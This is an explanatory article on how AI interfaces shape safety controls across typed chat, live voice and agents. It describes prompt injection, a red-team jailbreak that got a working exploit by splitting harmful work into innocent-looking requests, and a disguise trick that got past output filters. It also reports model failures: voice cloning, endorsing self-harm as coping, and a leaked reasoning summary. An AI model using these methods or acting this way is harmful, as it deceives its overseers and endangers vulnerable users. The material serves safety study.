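# AI interfaces and safety: from typed prompts to voice, image buttons, agents and camera glasses

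## How a request travels from a person to a model and back

An AI interface is the form in which people or programs reach an AI model. The most familiar is the chat box, where a person types a request and reads a written answer. Companies now also connect models to live voice calls, buttons under other people's photos, web browsers, email accounts and the cameras in glasses. These products come with safety controls, which are measures to stop a model from helping with serious harm, hurting its user or doing something nobody asked for. Developers train some of these controls into the model and build the rest into ordinary software around it. The interface matters a great deal for the software controls because it affects when and where they can run.

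### Model, application layer and interface

A product such as ChatGPT consists of a model and the software around it, called the application layer. The model is an enormous set of numbers produced by training, together with an architecture that specifies how to calculate with them. It takes in text and produces a continuation, but it cannot by itself open a web page, send an email or put a word on a screen. The application layer builds the model's input, passes on its output and carries out its actions. The interface is the part of this layer that the person uses. Programmers can also use the model without the company's app through an API, a direct connection for other software, but then they have to build the surrounding layer themselves.

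*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), by Sun, Parker and colleagues, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and found that regulators and researchers have drawn the boundary between model and system in conflicting ways. The authors propose to count only the trained numbers and the architecture as the model. A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that joins the parts. Under these definitions, safety filters belong to the system, even when a company sells the whole bundle as a "model". The authors also write that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model."

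The distinction between a model and the application built on it has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts of their application had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service back after OpenAI, the company behind it, added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service but may have left the data in the model untouched.

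A modality is the kind of signal that goes in or out, such as text, speech, images, video or on-screen actions. One interface can carry several modalities, as a chat box does when it accepts photos. *Interface Framework for Human-AI Collaboration within Intelligent User Interface Ecosystems* (Andru and Saksena, 2026) instead uses "modality" for screen layouts such as a prompt bar or a side panel. Modality matters for safety because a filter built for text cannot check a sound or a picture until something has turned it into text.

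### One typed request, step by step

Suppose a person types "cancel my hotel booking" into a general chat app that has no connection to the hotel. The request would pass through several control points, places where a safety check can happen, before it could affect the booking.

The application layer first assembles the model's input by combining the typed line with the earlier messages of the conversation and putting a system prompt in front. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the app, covering matters such as tone, the current date and subjects to avoid. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, but the model may not follow them.

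Many products also run an input classifier before the model starts. A classifier is a separate model that labels input or output as allowed or not allowed. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a safe or unsafe verdict with a score for each category of harm, and the application determines how to handle the request. It may let the request through, block it, ask the person to clarify, send it to a human reviewer or just log it. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can therefore handle the same score differently.

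An input check catches openly harmful requests and known patterns of attack, but it does worse when someone spreads a harmful purpose over several messages or hides it in an encoding or in the text of an image. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters check the conversation history and the text in images, and that developers treat filters as one of several safeguards. A threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms can miss many attacks, even when the classifier scores attacks above ordinary prompts on average, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its classifier for nuclear-weapons content flagged some harmless conversations.

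For the hotel request an input classifier has nothing to find. The four words are innocent, and they don't reveal whose booking it is.

The model then computes its answer. Its training acts as a control at this stage, because a well-trained model declines some requests and asks for clarification on others ("Which booking do you mean?"). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post on the company's public rules for model behaviour, notes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside it. The rules describe "the model, not the entire product", which also needs other layers, including monitoring and policy enforcement.

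After the model generates an answer, an output classifier can check it before it reaches the user. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, treats this check as a decision to release or block the answer. The check can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless, but it can also miss one. Anthropic's testers got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked fine to a classifier that checked only the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's remedy, an "exchange" classifier that checks the answer together with the request. In tests by human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) by more than half but needed 50% more computation.

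To reduce the computing its classifiers need, Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations as the model runs. The probe sends only suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The new arrangement adds about 1% to computing, and in a month of live use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

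After these checks the app displays the answer, perhaps a short guide to cancelling or a draft email to the hotel, but the booking still stands. The person reads the answer, notices that the free cancellation period ended yesterday, and decides whether to go on. This decision is also a good control point, because the person has information that no classifier has. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful control requires people to understand how the system reaches its decisions and to have a working means of intervening. A chat answer about a hotel does little to help the person understand how the system reached it, but the person can intervene simply by doing nothing.

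Finally, the application layer may keep a log, a stored record of requests, answers and classifier results. Reviewers can use it to find patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes interactions and searches the summaries for account-level problems, such as an automated influence campaign whose messages each look ordinary. The company can then warn the user or close the account, which may prevent further harm but comes too late for the harm already done.

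Whether the other checks come before the effect depends on what the effect is. In the booking example, every step up to the person's decision comes before anything changes. With instructions for a weapon, or a reply that deepens somebody's despair, reading the text is itself an effect, so the output check is the last one that can prevent it.

### One sequence of tokens

The application layer joins the system prompt, earlier messages and typed request into one sequence of tokens, so the model does not receive them through separate channels. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the software represents as numbers.

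OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a message format called "harmony" (OpenAI, 2025), in which every message has a role. A system message holds basic settings, a developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, a user message holds the person's request, an assistant message holds the model's own output, and a tool message holds what a piece of software sent back. Special tokens mark the start of each message, the end of its label and the end of its content. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to system messages, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages, in that order.

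The model has learned the ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the role markers as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse, and this reliance on learning is the weak spot. An operating system can stop one program from writing to another's memory, but a language model has no equivalent barrier between an instruction and a passage it is only supposed to summarise. Both are tokens in the same sequence, and both affect the calculation. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone tries to make a model follow someone other than its user by planting text in material the model reads. There is little such material in a plain chat about a hotel, but a lot once the model reads web pages.

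### The same booking in three interfaces

A person can also speak the hotel request in a live call or give it to an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. In the table, the chat app and the voice assistant can only give advice, while the agent works in a browser where the person is already logged in to the booking site.

| Control point | Typed into a chat | Spoken in a live call | Given to a logged-in agent |
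|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the request | Before the model starts | Often while the reply is under way | Before the first step; web pages come in later |
| The model's training | Applies to text | Has to work for speech | Has to cover actions too |
| Check on the output | Before display | During the spoken reply | Before each action |
| The person's decision | After reading, before acting | After listening, before acting | Gone, unless the agent stops to ask |
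| Log | Text | Audio or an imperfect transcript | Actions as well as text |

In the call, the control points mostly remain, but their timing changes. A speech-to-speech model works directly from audio, so a text classifier needs a transcript that the model does not. OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript of the user's latest words can arrive after the model has begun to reply, and that it is only a rough guide to how the model interpreted the audio. If, for example, the person says "the booking on the thirteenth" and the transcript has "thirtieth", the classifier and the model are working on different requests, and reviewers who later read the log see the wrong one.

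By default, OpenAI's toolkit checks the transcript of a spoken reply every 100 characters and once more at the end. Speaking takes longer than generating the words, so the software can often, but not always, cut the voice off before the listener hears the offending part. A developer who wants the stricter order of the chat box can switch off automatic replies and inspect each turn before the model answers, but this adds a pause to products whose appeal is that they respond without one. OpenAI's newer voice models are full-duplex, meaning that they listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run "as the conversation unfolds" and can steer, interrupt or end the call.

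The agent changes more of this process because its model can act by writing a tool call, a structured message that names a piece of software and supplies the details. In the weather lookup in OpenAI's guide, the model writes the name of the function and the city, then stops. The application runs the function and appends the result to the sequence as a tool message, and the model continues from there. For the hotel, the first call might open the list of bookings and return a page showing two. The next call might then press "cancel" on one of them.

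If an agent cancels the wrong booking, a content filter won't catch the mistake, because the request and the text of the tool call are both harmless. Even a perfect log can't restore the booking if the room has since sold out. In a chat, the person was protected by the time between reading the model's answer and acting on it, which agents are designed to remove.

A tool call creates a control point that chat never needed, after the model writes an action and before the software performs it. In OpenAI's voice toolkit, developers can mark a tool so that the application must ask the person before running it, which is known as an approval prompt. They can also let one answer apply for the rest of the session, but this removes much of the protection. The model's training can help too, and OpenAI wants its models to favour reversible steps and minimise irreversible ones. But the company weighs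 that against finishing the task quickly, and the task itself, such as cancelling something, may be irreversible.

### Three claims to test

The booking example suggests three claims, each of which real products could prove wrong.

The interface limits which controls are feasible at a delay and cost that people will accept. A developer can hold back a voice reply for checking, for example, but most would rather not. Engineering also affects what is feasible. Anthropic cut the extra computing its classifiers required from 23.7% to about 1% without changing the interface. A control may therefore be missing because nobody has yet made it efficient enough, rather than because of the interface.

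Safe behaviour in one interface does not automatically carry over to another. A model that reliably refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request when it is spoken or when the answer is an action. Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI built new tests around the way people use voice. This shows that the company did not assume safe behaviour would carry over, but it does not show that carry-over fails. A clean test would keep the model the same and change only the interface. Companies tend to launch a new interface with a new model, as OpenAI did here, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused any difference in behaviour.

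People can begin to misuse a new interface feature, or be harmed by it, before the company adds a control that works. This lag is not inevitable. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods, protections against prompt injection and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

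## The typed chat box and the controls it made possible

People typed to computers as if to another person long before ChatGPT. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed, and it was convincing enough to trouble him. For decades afterwards, most AI was specialised software that didn't involve conversation. A recent example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anybody type a request in ordinary language and get a written answer. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) credits that release with making conversation the standard form of AI in the public mind. By late 2025 ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together had billions of monthly users.

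Public figures give only a rough idea of how much of this use is still typed. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, of whom 250 million used voice, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter Big Technology. Almost four in five users therefore did not speak to it in a given week. The voice figure includes dictation, and many voice users presumably also type, so the typed share of messages is probably even higher, unless voice users send far more messages than everyone else. In July, Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026) reported 150 million weekly users for ChatGPT Voice, but that figure may exclude dictation, so the difference between the two may not reflect growth.

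The box also handles more than text. In OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, multimedia is the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. The figure measures what people use ChatGPT for, not how they entered the request. OpenAI's usage data leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

### Why text suits safety work

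Classifiers, search tools and human reviewers already work with text, so they can use a typed request as it is. The application layer can check a written answer before displaying it, and the company can then store the answer cheaply and search it by word. The user can also reread it or show it to someone who knows more.

The way people use chat adds to the protection, because most requests leave the person to decide what to do next. OpenAI's 2025 study *How people are using ChatGPT* found that people asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and for output, such as a draft or a plan, in 40%. By October 2026, practical advice had become the largest category at 28.1% of requests, while writing had fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Leaving the decision to the person is a weak safeguard, though, when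 that person is fourteen, in despair, or looking for a harmful answer.

Text is also easy to turn into tests. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes two kinds of test that rely almost entirely on generating and grading text. In the single-turn tests, Anthropic sends the model individual prompts covering 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages, and counts how often the answer gives no help with the harm. For the multi-turn tests, staff experts describe an imaginary user's personality, goals and tactics. An older Claude model then writes that user's messages, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. Anthropic can rerun these tests on each new model. To test live speech the same way, it would also have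 to generate accents, background noise and interruptions.

Experts then read the transcripts, which can reveal faults that a pass rate doesn't show. Reviewers of Opus 5 noticed that its replies to people at risk of self-harm were often long and roundabout, which could overwhelm someone who was struggling.

These controls don't help much when no single text is harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes how the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking tools out of the model. Requests that stated the aim triggered the safeguards. The testers had more success when they split a task into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall objective. In four sessions they got a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), though each time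 they needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps. A classifier that judged every message correctly could still have let these requests through, because Anthropic's policy allowed each of them.

Some chat products have also started to show a summary of the model's reasoning alongside the answer, and that summary needs checking too. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 disclosed cases, a few of them in child safety tests, where the summary contained sensitive material that the answer had correctly withheld.

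### The same model with and without a system prompt

A model can respond to the same typed words quite differently depending on the software around it. Anthropic measures this by testing its models in two set-ups that both take typed text and return text. One is the API without a system prompt, so the model receives only the user's messages. The other adds a near-final version of the system prompt, including safety instructions, from claude.ai, the company's consumer chat app.

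The table gives the API result first and the claude.ai result second. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are the general-release versions of models that Anthropic also offers to vetted users, under the name Mythos, with fewer safeguards.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Harmless requests refused | Self-harm conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 96.94% / 98.51% | 0.01% / 0.49% | 58% / 96% |
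| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% | 69% / 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% | 60% / 94% |

For Opus 5, the system prompt cut harmful answers from about 37 to 15 per thousand harmful requests, but raised needless refusals from about one to five per thousand harmless requests on sensitive subjects. When these harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about six to one, the prompt adds more needless refusals than the number of harmful answers it prevents. It may still be worth using, because a needless refusal usually wastes a minute of someone's time, while a harmful answer can do far more damage.

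In the Opus 5 comparison, extended reasoning may account for some of the gap, because the API score averages runs with it on and off, while claude.ai always has it on. Fable 5.1 always reasons at length in both set-ups, and Anthropic tested it without the other live safeguards. Its gap is wider, with harmful answers falling from about 53 to 5 per thousand, which is good evidence that the system prompt itself causes much of the drop.

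The prompt's effect varies by model and topic. In multi-turn child safety tests, Fable 5.1 scored 84% on the API and 100% on claude.ai. In multi-turn tests about elections, Opus 5 scored 91% on both. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored lower on child safety with the prompt (85%) than without it (92%).

The self-harm results show both the speed and the limits of this control. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that the underlying model handled long conversations about self-harm somewhat worse than an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Scores fell from 70% to between 54% and 58%, with margins of error of 13 or 14 points, so some of the drop may be chance. But reviewers who read the conversations also saw specific faults. The model more often suggested substitute behaviours whose value clinicians dispute, and it offered diagnoses the user hadn't mentioned. It sometimes endorsed a user's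 reluctance to seek professional help, or agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope.

Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt before release and reported that such updates had largely fixed the regressions. That describes the score, which reached 96%, better than it describes the individual faults. The disputed suggestions and the diagnoses became less frequent, and the new instructions partly fixed the responses about professional help. Agreement that self-harm works as a coping method was harder to reduce, and Anthropic wrote that it might have to address this in training. In September the company found the same tendency in Fable 5.1 and added another instruction, which again helped only partly.

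A system prompt is a quick fix, but it applies only to people who use the product that contains it. Someone in distress who uses another company's app built on the same model depends on the instructions that company wrote. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. Someone who wants harmful answers can also use the API without the instructions, so a system prompt protects best when the user isn't trying to get around it.

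All these scores come from simulated users and Anthropic's own grading, and small differences mean little. Between the June and September system cards, Fable 5's claude.ai score on harmful requests rose from 98.51% to 99.54%, while its API score did not change. Anthropic attributes changes like this to routine updates to its tests. The self-harm gap is much too large for such updates to explain. Some of the safety people associate with chat therefore comes from instructions that a company could also use for a voice call or a button, if the model follows them equally well there.

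### The case against chat as the default

Ghosh and colleagues, four researchers with ties to universities and AI companies, think the convergence on chat was a mistake. They argue that it erodes "user agency", meaning people's capacity to direct their use of AI and judge the results. Part of their paper concerns jobs, energy and the concentration of economic power. The part about the interface rests on four premises, and for each one we need to separate what chat causes from what would happen with any general-purpose model. An appendix helps with this. In it, they rate how strongly each harm is tied to language models without a chat interface, chatbots of any kind (including old rule-based ones), chatbots built on language models, and task-specific AI.

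They begin with the fact that a chatbot usually gives one confident answer, while a search engine lists sources that may disagree, so a chatbot's reader may never learn what was left out. As evidence of narrowing, they cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which models of different sizes and from different companies all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor about time. But they themselves trace this sameness to the models' shared training data and similar training methods, so a menu or slider connected to those models would have the same problem. The interface determines how many answers appear at once. A chat app could easily show three, but that would not broaden a reader's view much if the model produced only two ideas.

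The next premise is that chat hides how the model selected its material. Users can't trace the reasoning as they could in a good reference work, and citations may make things worse by making an answer with subtle errors look already checked. Ghosh and colleagues add that a chat feels like cooperative question and answer, so people don't expect to dispute the reply, and the follow-up questions that chatbots offer move them on to the next subject. These last effects do concern chat, but the underlying opacity isn't specific to it. The appendix ties transparency problems strongly to language models with or without a chat interface.

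The application layer can also hide choices. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to alter some requests about building advanced AI models, and steer the model's answers, without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after an angry reaction. A company could do the same behind a button, where users would see even less text that might reveal it.

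The paper also blames chat for lowering the barrier to misuse, since anyone who can describe a fake picture can now get one. It cites a generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused a brief dip in the stock market in May 2023. This is the weakest of the four premises as an argument about chat. The paper's other examples include "nudification" websites, where a person uploads a photo and receives a fake nude without any conversation, and image editing under other people's posts on X, which a later section covers. The appendix rates this harm as largely inapplicable to chatbots and strongly tied to language models. It also rates the harm as inapplicable to task-specific AI, which seems inconsistent with the nudification example, since those sites do only one task. Easy access to a capable image generator is enough to cause the harm, and a button can be easier to use than a text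 box.

The remaining premise, about habits of reliance, contains two claims. The first is that people lose skills. A spreadsheet makes its user write out the assumptions as formulas, whereas a chatbot delivers the finished result, so over time people may stop practising the steps in between. That may well happen, but it doesn't require a chat. One of the studies cited for this claim, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at doctors who used a specialised medical AI tool during colonoscopies. The second claim is that conversation draws people into something like a relationship. Someone starts with homework help and gradually moves on to private troubles in the same window, and the chatbot responds warmly at every step. This claim depends on the chat form more than anything else in the argument does, because a tool that stops after one request doesn't allow that gradual shift.

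The evidence for the relationship claim is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues cite studies that link heavier use of chatbots for companionship to lower well-being, but this may be because lonely people use them more. Anthropic's tests lend some indirect support. On the API, Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 99.28% of single messages that might indicate a risk of self-harm, but behaved appropriately in only 69% of whole conversations. These numbers overstate the effect of length, because the tests differ in difficulty and one bad reply fails an entire conversation, but the model still went wrong most often in long conversations.

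As alternatives, Ghosh and colleagues propose sliders, adjustable simulations, rule-based editors and structured queries, all of which let people see how changing the input changes the output. They also want AI broken into separate components that users or institutions can inspect and replace, and single-task tools that fit into existing ways of working. Two of their examples come from companies that also make chatbots: Anthropic's Claude Design, which lets people edit a generated canvas directly, and Google's NotebookLM, which organises its answers around documents the user has uploaded and cites them in the text. They recommend that chatbots give several answers to questions with no single correct one, provide explanations, and have tighter protection against harmful images. They want governments to favour task-specific systems when buying software for schools, hospitals and public offices.

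The authors concede that conversation benefits people with certain disabilities, language learners and those who struggle with ordinary software, and that carefully designed mental health chatbots with a narrow purpose can help a little. They object to chat as the universal interface, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to evaluate the alternatives and study the long-term effects of chat. They present no experiment in which people use the same model through a chat box and through another interface, so it's difficult to know how much a slider would improve on a chatbot that showed its sources and offered a second opinion.

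### An open text box or a fixed menu

Suppose the hotel replaces its chat assistant with a form that lists the guest's two bookings and offers three actions for each: cancel, change the dates or send a receipt. A developer can test all six combinations before launch, but couldn't test every sentence a guest might type into the chat.

The form also rules out entire kinds of misuse. It has no field where someone could ask for chemical instructions or wear a model down over twenty messages. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures in several subject areas clustered in requests presented as a mock-up, a story or a role-play, and an attacker can't enter such a request through a menu. The form prevents some honest mistakes as well. A guest who picks a booking from a list makes clear which one they mean, though they can still pick the wrong one.

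The drawback is that the form can't handle requests its designer didn't foresee. A guest whose mother is in hospital may want to ask whether the hotel would waive the cancellation fee, and the form has no button for that. With the claude.ai system prompt, Opus 5 refused 0.47% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, whereas a menu in effect refuses every unlisted request, good or bad. That is acceptable for a hotel that guests can telephone, but it would rule out much of what people use ChatGPT for, since nobody could list all the practical advice people might need. A menu also gives no sign that the person using it is in distress. It involves a form of the hidden selection that Ghosh and colleagues criticise, because a designer decides which requests to include and users can't contest that choice through the menu.

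A menu can also include harmful actions by design, such as a button that undresses people in photos. If it has a box marked "other", users can type free text again. And a menu doesn't prevent prompt injection if the model behind it reads guest reviews or web pages.

A developer can combine the two by letting people type freely while limiting what the software may do. The guest writes about the hospital, the model matches the message to a permitted action or passes it to staff, and the guest confirms any action in an approval prompt. The model may still choose the wrong action, but only from the permitted ones. This works for bookings because the harm would come from the action. It wouldn't have helped in the self-harm conversations in Anthropic's tests, where the model had no actions to take and the harm could come from its reply.

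## Live voice conversation: OpenAI's GPT-Live

A chat app can hold back a reply while it is checked, but if a voice assistant does the same, the person on the call notices the silence. OpenAI has built ChatGPT's voice feature in three ways. Each new design made the conversation smoother and left less room for a check before the person hears the reply. The latest is GPT-Live, a full-duplex voice model released on 8 July 2026.

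### Three ways to build a talking assistant

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The first turned speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote an answer, and the third read it aloud. Engineers call this a cascade. The software waits for the user to finish speaking and writes a transcript, so an input check can run before the language model starts. The answer is also text before it becomes sound, so an output check can run on that text. If a user asks about a hotel booking on the thirteenth and the first model writes "thirtieth", the answer will be wrong, but the input check, the language model and the log will all contain the same wrong date.

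The language model in a cascade never receives the person's voice, so it can't copy the voice or identify the speaker from it. It also can't detect crying. OpenAI moved on from this design because the replies were slow and stilted, and because information could get lost between the models.

The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single speech-to-speech model, so the transcript became a by-product. The model still took turns, so an input check could run after the person stopped speaking, if the transcript was ready by then. But the software treated silence as the end of a turn, and a pause for thought or background noise could trigger a reply too early, in which case a classifier would also be checking an incomplete request.

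GPT-Live keeps processing the person's speech while it generates its own, so the conversation has no fixed turns. It chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while someone is talking, or stay silent while they think.

Safety checks on a live voice call have to work from an incomplete transcript. For example, "How do I kill" may be the start of a question about a frozen computer program. A classifier that waits for the rest of the sentence will judge it better, but by then the model may have started to respond. The checks therefore run alongside the conversation without delaying it.

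### What one second costs

Suppose the voice speaks 2.5 words a second, and a safety check stops it one second after the listener hears the first harmful word. The listener will hear two or three more words in that time. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon gains almost nothing from three words, because the full instructions would take minutes to read out. But a one-word reply can hurt a person who asks whether their family would be better off without them.

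The app could hold back all audio for a second so that the check always finishes first. GPT-4o, OpenAI's first model to take in and produce speech directly, responded to audio in 0.32 seconds on average, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes as similar to human response time in a conversation. An extra second would make that gap about four times as long. In a full-duplex call, small signals such as "mhmm" would also come a second late and overlap with the person's next sentence.

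A turn-based model can avoid part of this trade-off by generating speech faster than the app plays it. OpenAI's developer toolkit runs a check every 100 characters, which is about 17 words or nearly seven seconds of speech. If the model generates speech three times as fast as the app plays it, those words are ready after 2.2 seconds, and a half-second check finishes at 2.7 seconds. By then the listener has heard six or seven words, and the app can still stop the other ten. Checking smaller pieces would catch problems sooner but give the classifier less context.

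A full-duplex model probably can't work that far ahead. Speech prepared several seconds in advance would ignore anything the person said in the meantime, which the model is designed to respond to. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor its system card gives the speed of the live checks or how much audio GPT-Live generates in advance, so outsiders would have to measure how much a listener hears before a check takes effect.

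### The risks that GPT-4o's voice added

OpenAI had already found several risks specific to voice while preparing GPT-4o. From March to June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make the model misbehave. They started with single exchanges and finished with live calls in the iPhone app.

In rare cases, the model began to speak in the user's voice without being asked. A person could also try to make it imitate somebody else for a scam. OpenAI trained the model to use preset voices made with actors, and added a classifier that compares the voice with the approved one during the reply. If they don't match, the software cuts the reply off. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. It checks the audio rather than a transcript because a copied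 voice can say ordinary words.

A model that receives voices might also identify the people speaking, for example in a secret recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers unless the content of the recording reveals who they are. The model could name Abraham Lincoln as the source of a famous line read by a stranger, but it should not name a celebrity who says something random. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The share of permitted questions answered correctly rose from 70% to 83%, and the released model wrongly declined the rest.

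OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to guess how intelligent someone is from their voice, and to answer cautiously when asked about an accent. The early version handled such questions correctly 60% of the time, and the released version did so 84% of the time.

To detect harmful content, OpenAI ran its existing text classifier over transcripts of both sides of the call. The company was stricter about erotic and violent speech because it thought such content might affect people more when spoken than when written. It also tested whether the model's training carried over from text to speech by converting written test prompts to audio. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, which is good evidence that the training carried over, since only the modality changed.

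The test audio was clean synthetic speech, but real calls are messier. Testers saw the model's safety weaken with poor recordings, background noise and echoes, and when somebody interrupted a reply. OpenAI called the evidence anecdotal and gave no numbers. Interruptions are especially relevant to GPT-Live because OpenAI designed it to let people interrupt freely.

### Checks during a GPT-Live call

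OpenAI designed GPT-Live's protections to match those of its text models, with some additions for voice. When checks running during the conversation detect something potentially unsafe, the software can steer or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In conversations about self-harm, these can include a crisis helpline. In higher-risk cases, the software can end the call.

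These responses suit different harms. Ending the call makes sense for someone who keeps asking about biological weapons, but it could make things worse for a person in despair who has just started to talk. A spoken message or a change of direction keeps that person on the line, though the outcome then still depends partly on the model's training.

False alarms are also more disruptive in a call. A chat user who gets a needless refusal can reread it and rephrase the request, while a caller may lose track of the conversation or have the call end. OpenAI gives no figures for how often GPT-Live's live checks catch harmful speech or interrupt harmless conversations. Those figures would be the most useful ones for comparing these checks with a chat box's.

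OpenAI trained the model to behave appropriately with teenagers, and parents can decide whether their child may use voice. Parents with linked accounts may get a notification when there are signs of possible self-harm. After a call, OpenAI uses the same monitoring and enforcement as for text. It can also degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it in the biological and chemical domain.

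OpenAI's testers attacked the models with the surrounding protections switched off to see how well the training worked on its own. They ran one round before the models had any safety training and two more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. They tried voices that sounded like children's, distorted audio, impersonation and scams. The models followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation from the start, but sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm became priorities for further work. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but it published no scores from these rounds.

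### The safety scores

OpenAI published scores from two sets of automated tests. One set used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. The other used prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. Both sets compare GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, with the corresponding versions of Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better, and 0.97 presumably means that 97 of 100 replies were safe.

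These are the results on real prompts:

| Subject | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 mini | Advanced Voice Mode mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Self-harm | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

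And these are the results on synthetic prompts, which also covered hate and gore:

| Subject | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 mini | Advanced Voice Mode mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gore | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Hate | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Mental health | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
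| Personal data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

On real prompts, GPT-Live-1 improved most on illicit behaviour, where its unsafe replies fell from 26 to 3 per hundred. On synthetic prompts about self-harm, they fell from 28 to 2 per hundred.

However, the comparison is biased towards GPT-Live because OpenAI built the real-prompt tests around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses. If two models are equally safe but have different weaknesses, a test built from one model's mistakes will make the other look safer. The synthetic prompts are better evidence of progress because OpenAI generated them from policies instead of collecting them from failed conversations, although they also concentrate on subjects where it expected its older models to struggle.

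Emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on an AI for emotional support, is the exception to the general improvement. OpenAI had seen hints of attachment in 2024, when early users said things to GPT-4o such as "This is our last day together." On real prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from its predecessor's 0.88, even though OpenAI had chosen the cases with the older model's weaknesses in mind. OpenAI reports that the drop is not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. If each prompt produced one pass or fail, a drop of this size would be significant with about 270 prompts per model, so the test probably contained fewer. A larger test could settle whether the new model is worse.

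On synthetic prompts the same score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. Both results can be right because the tests contain different kinds of conversation. Synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed problems, including some that seldom appear in real recordings. The real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI adds that failures in these conversations can be subtler and less severe. Emotional reliance often develops over many friendly exchanges, none of which would look alarming in a test prompt, so the real-prompt result deserves more weight here, despite its uncertainty.

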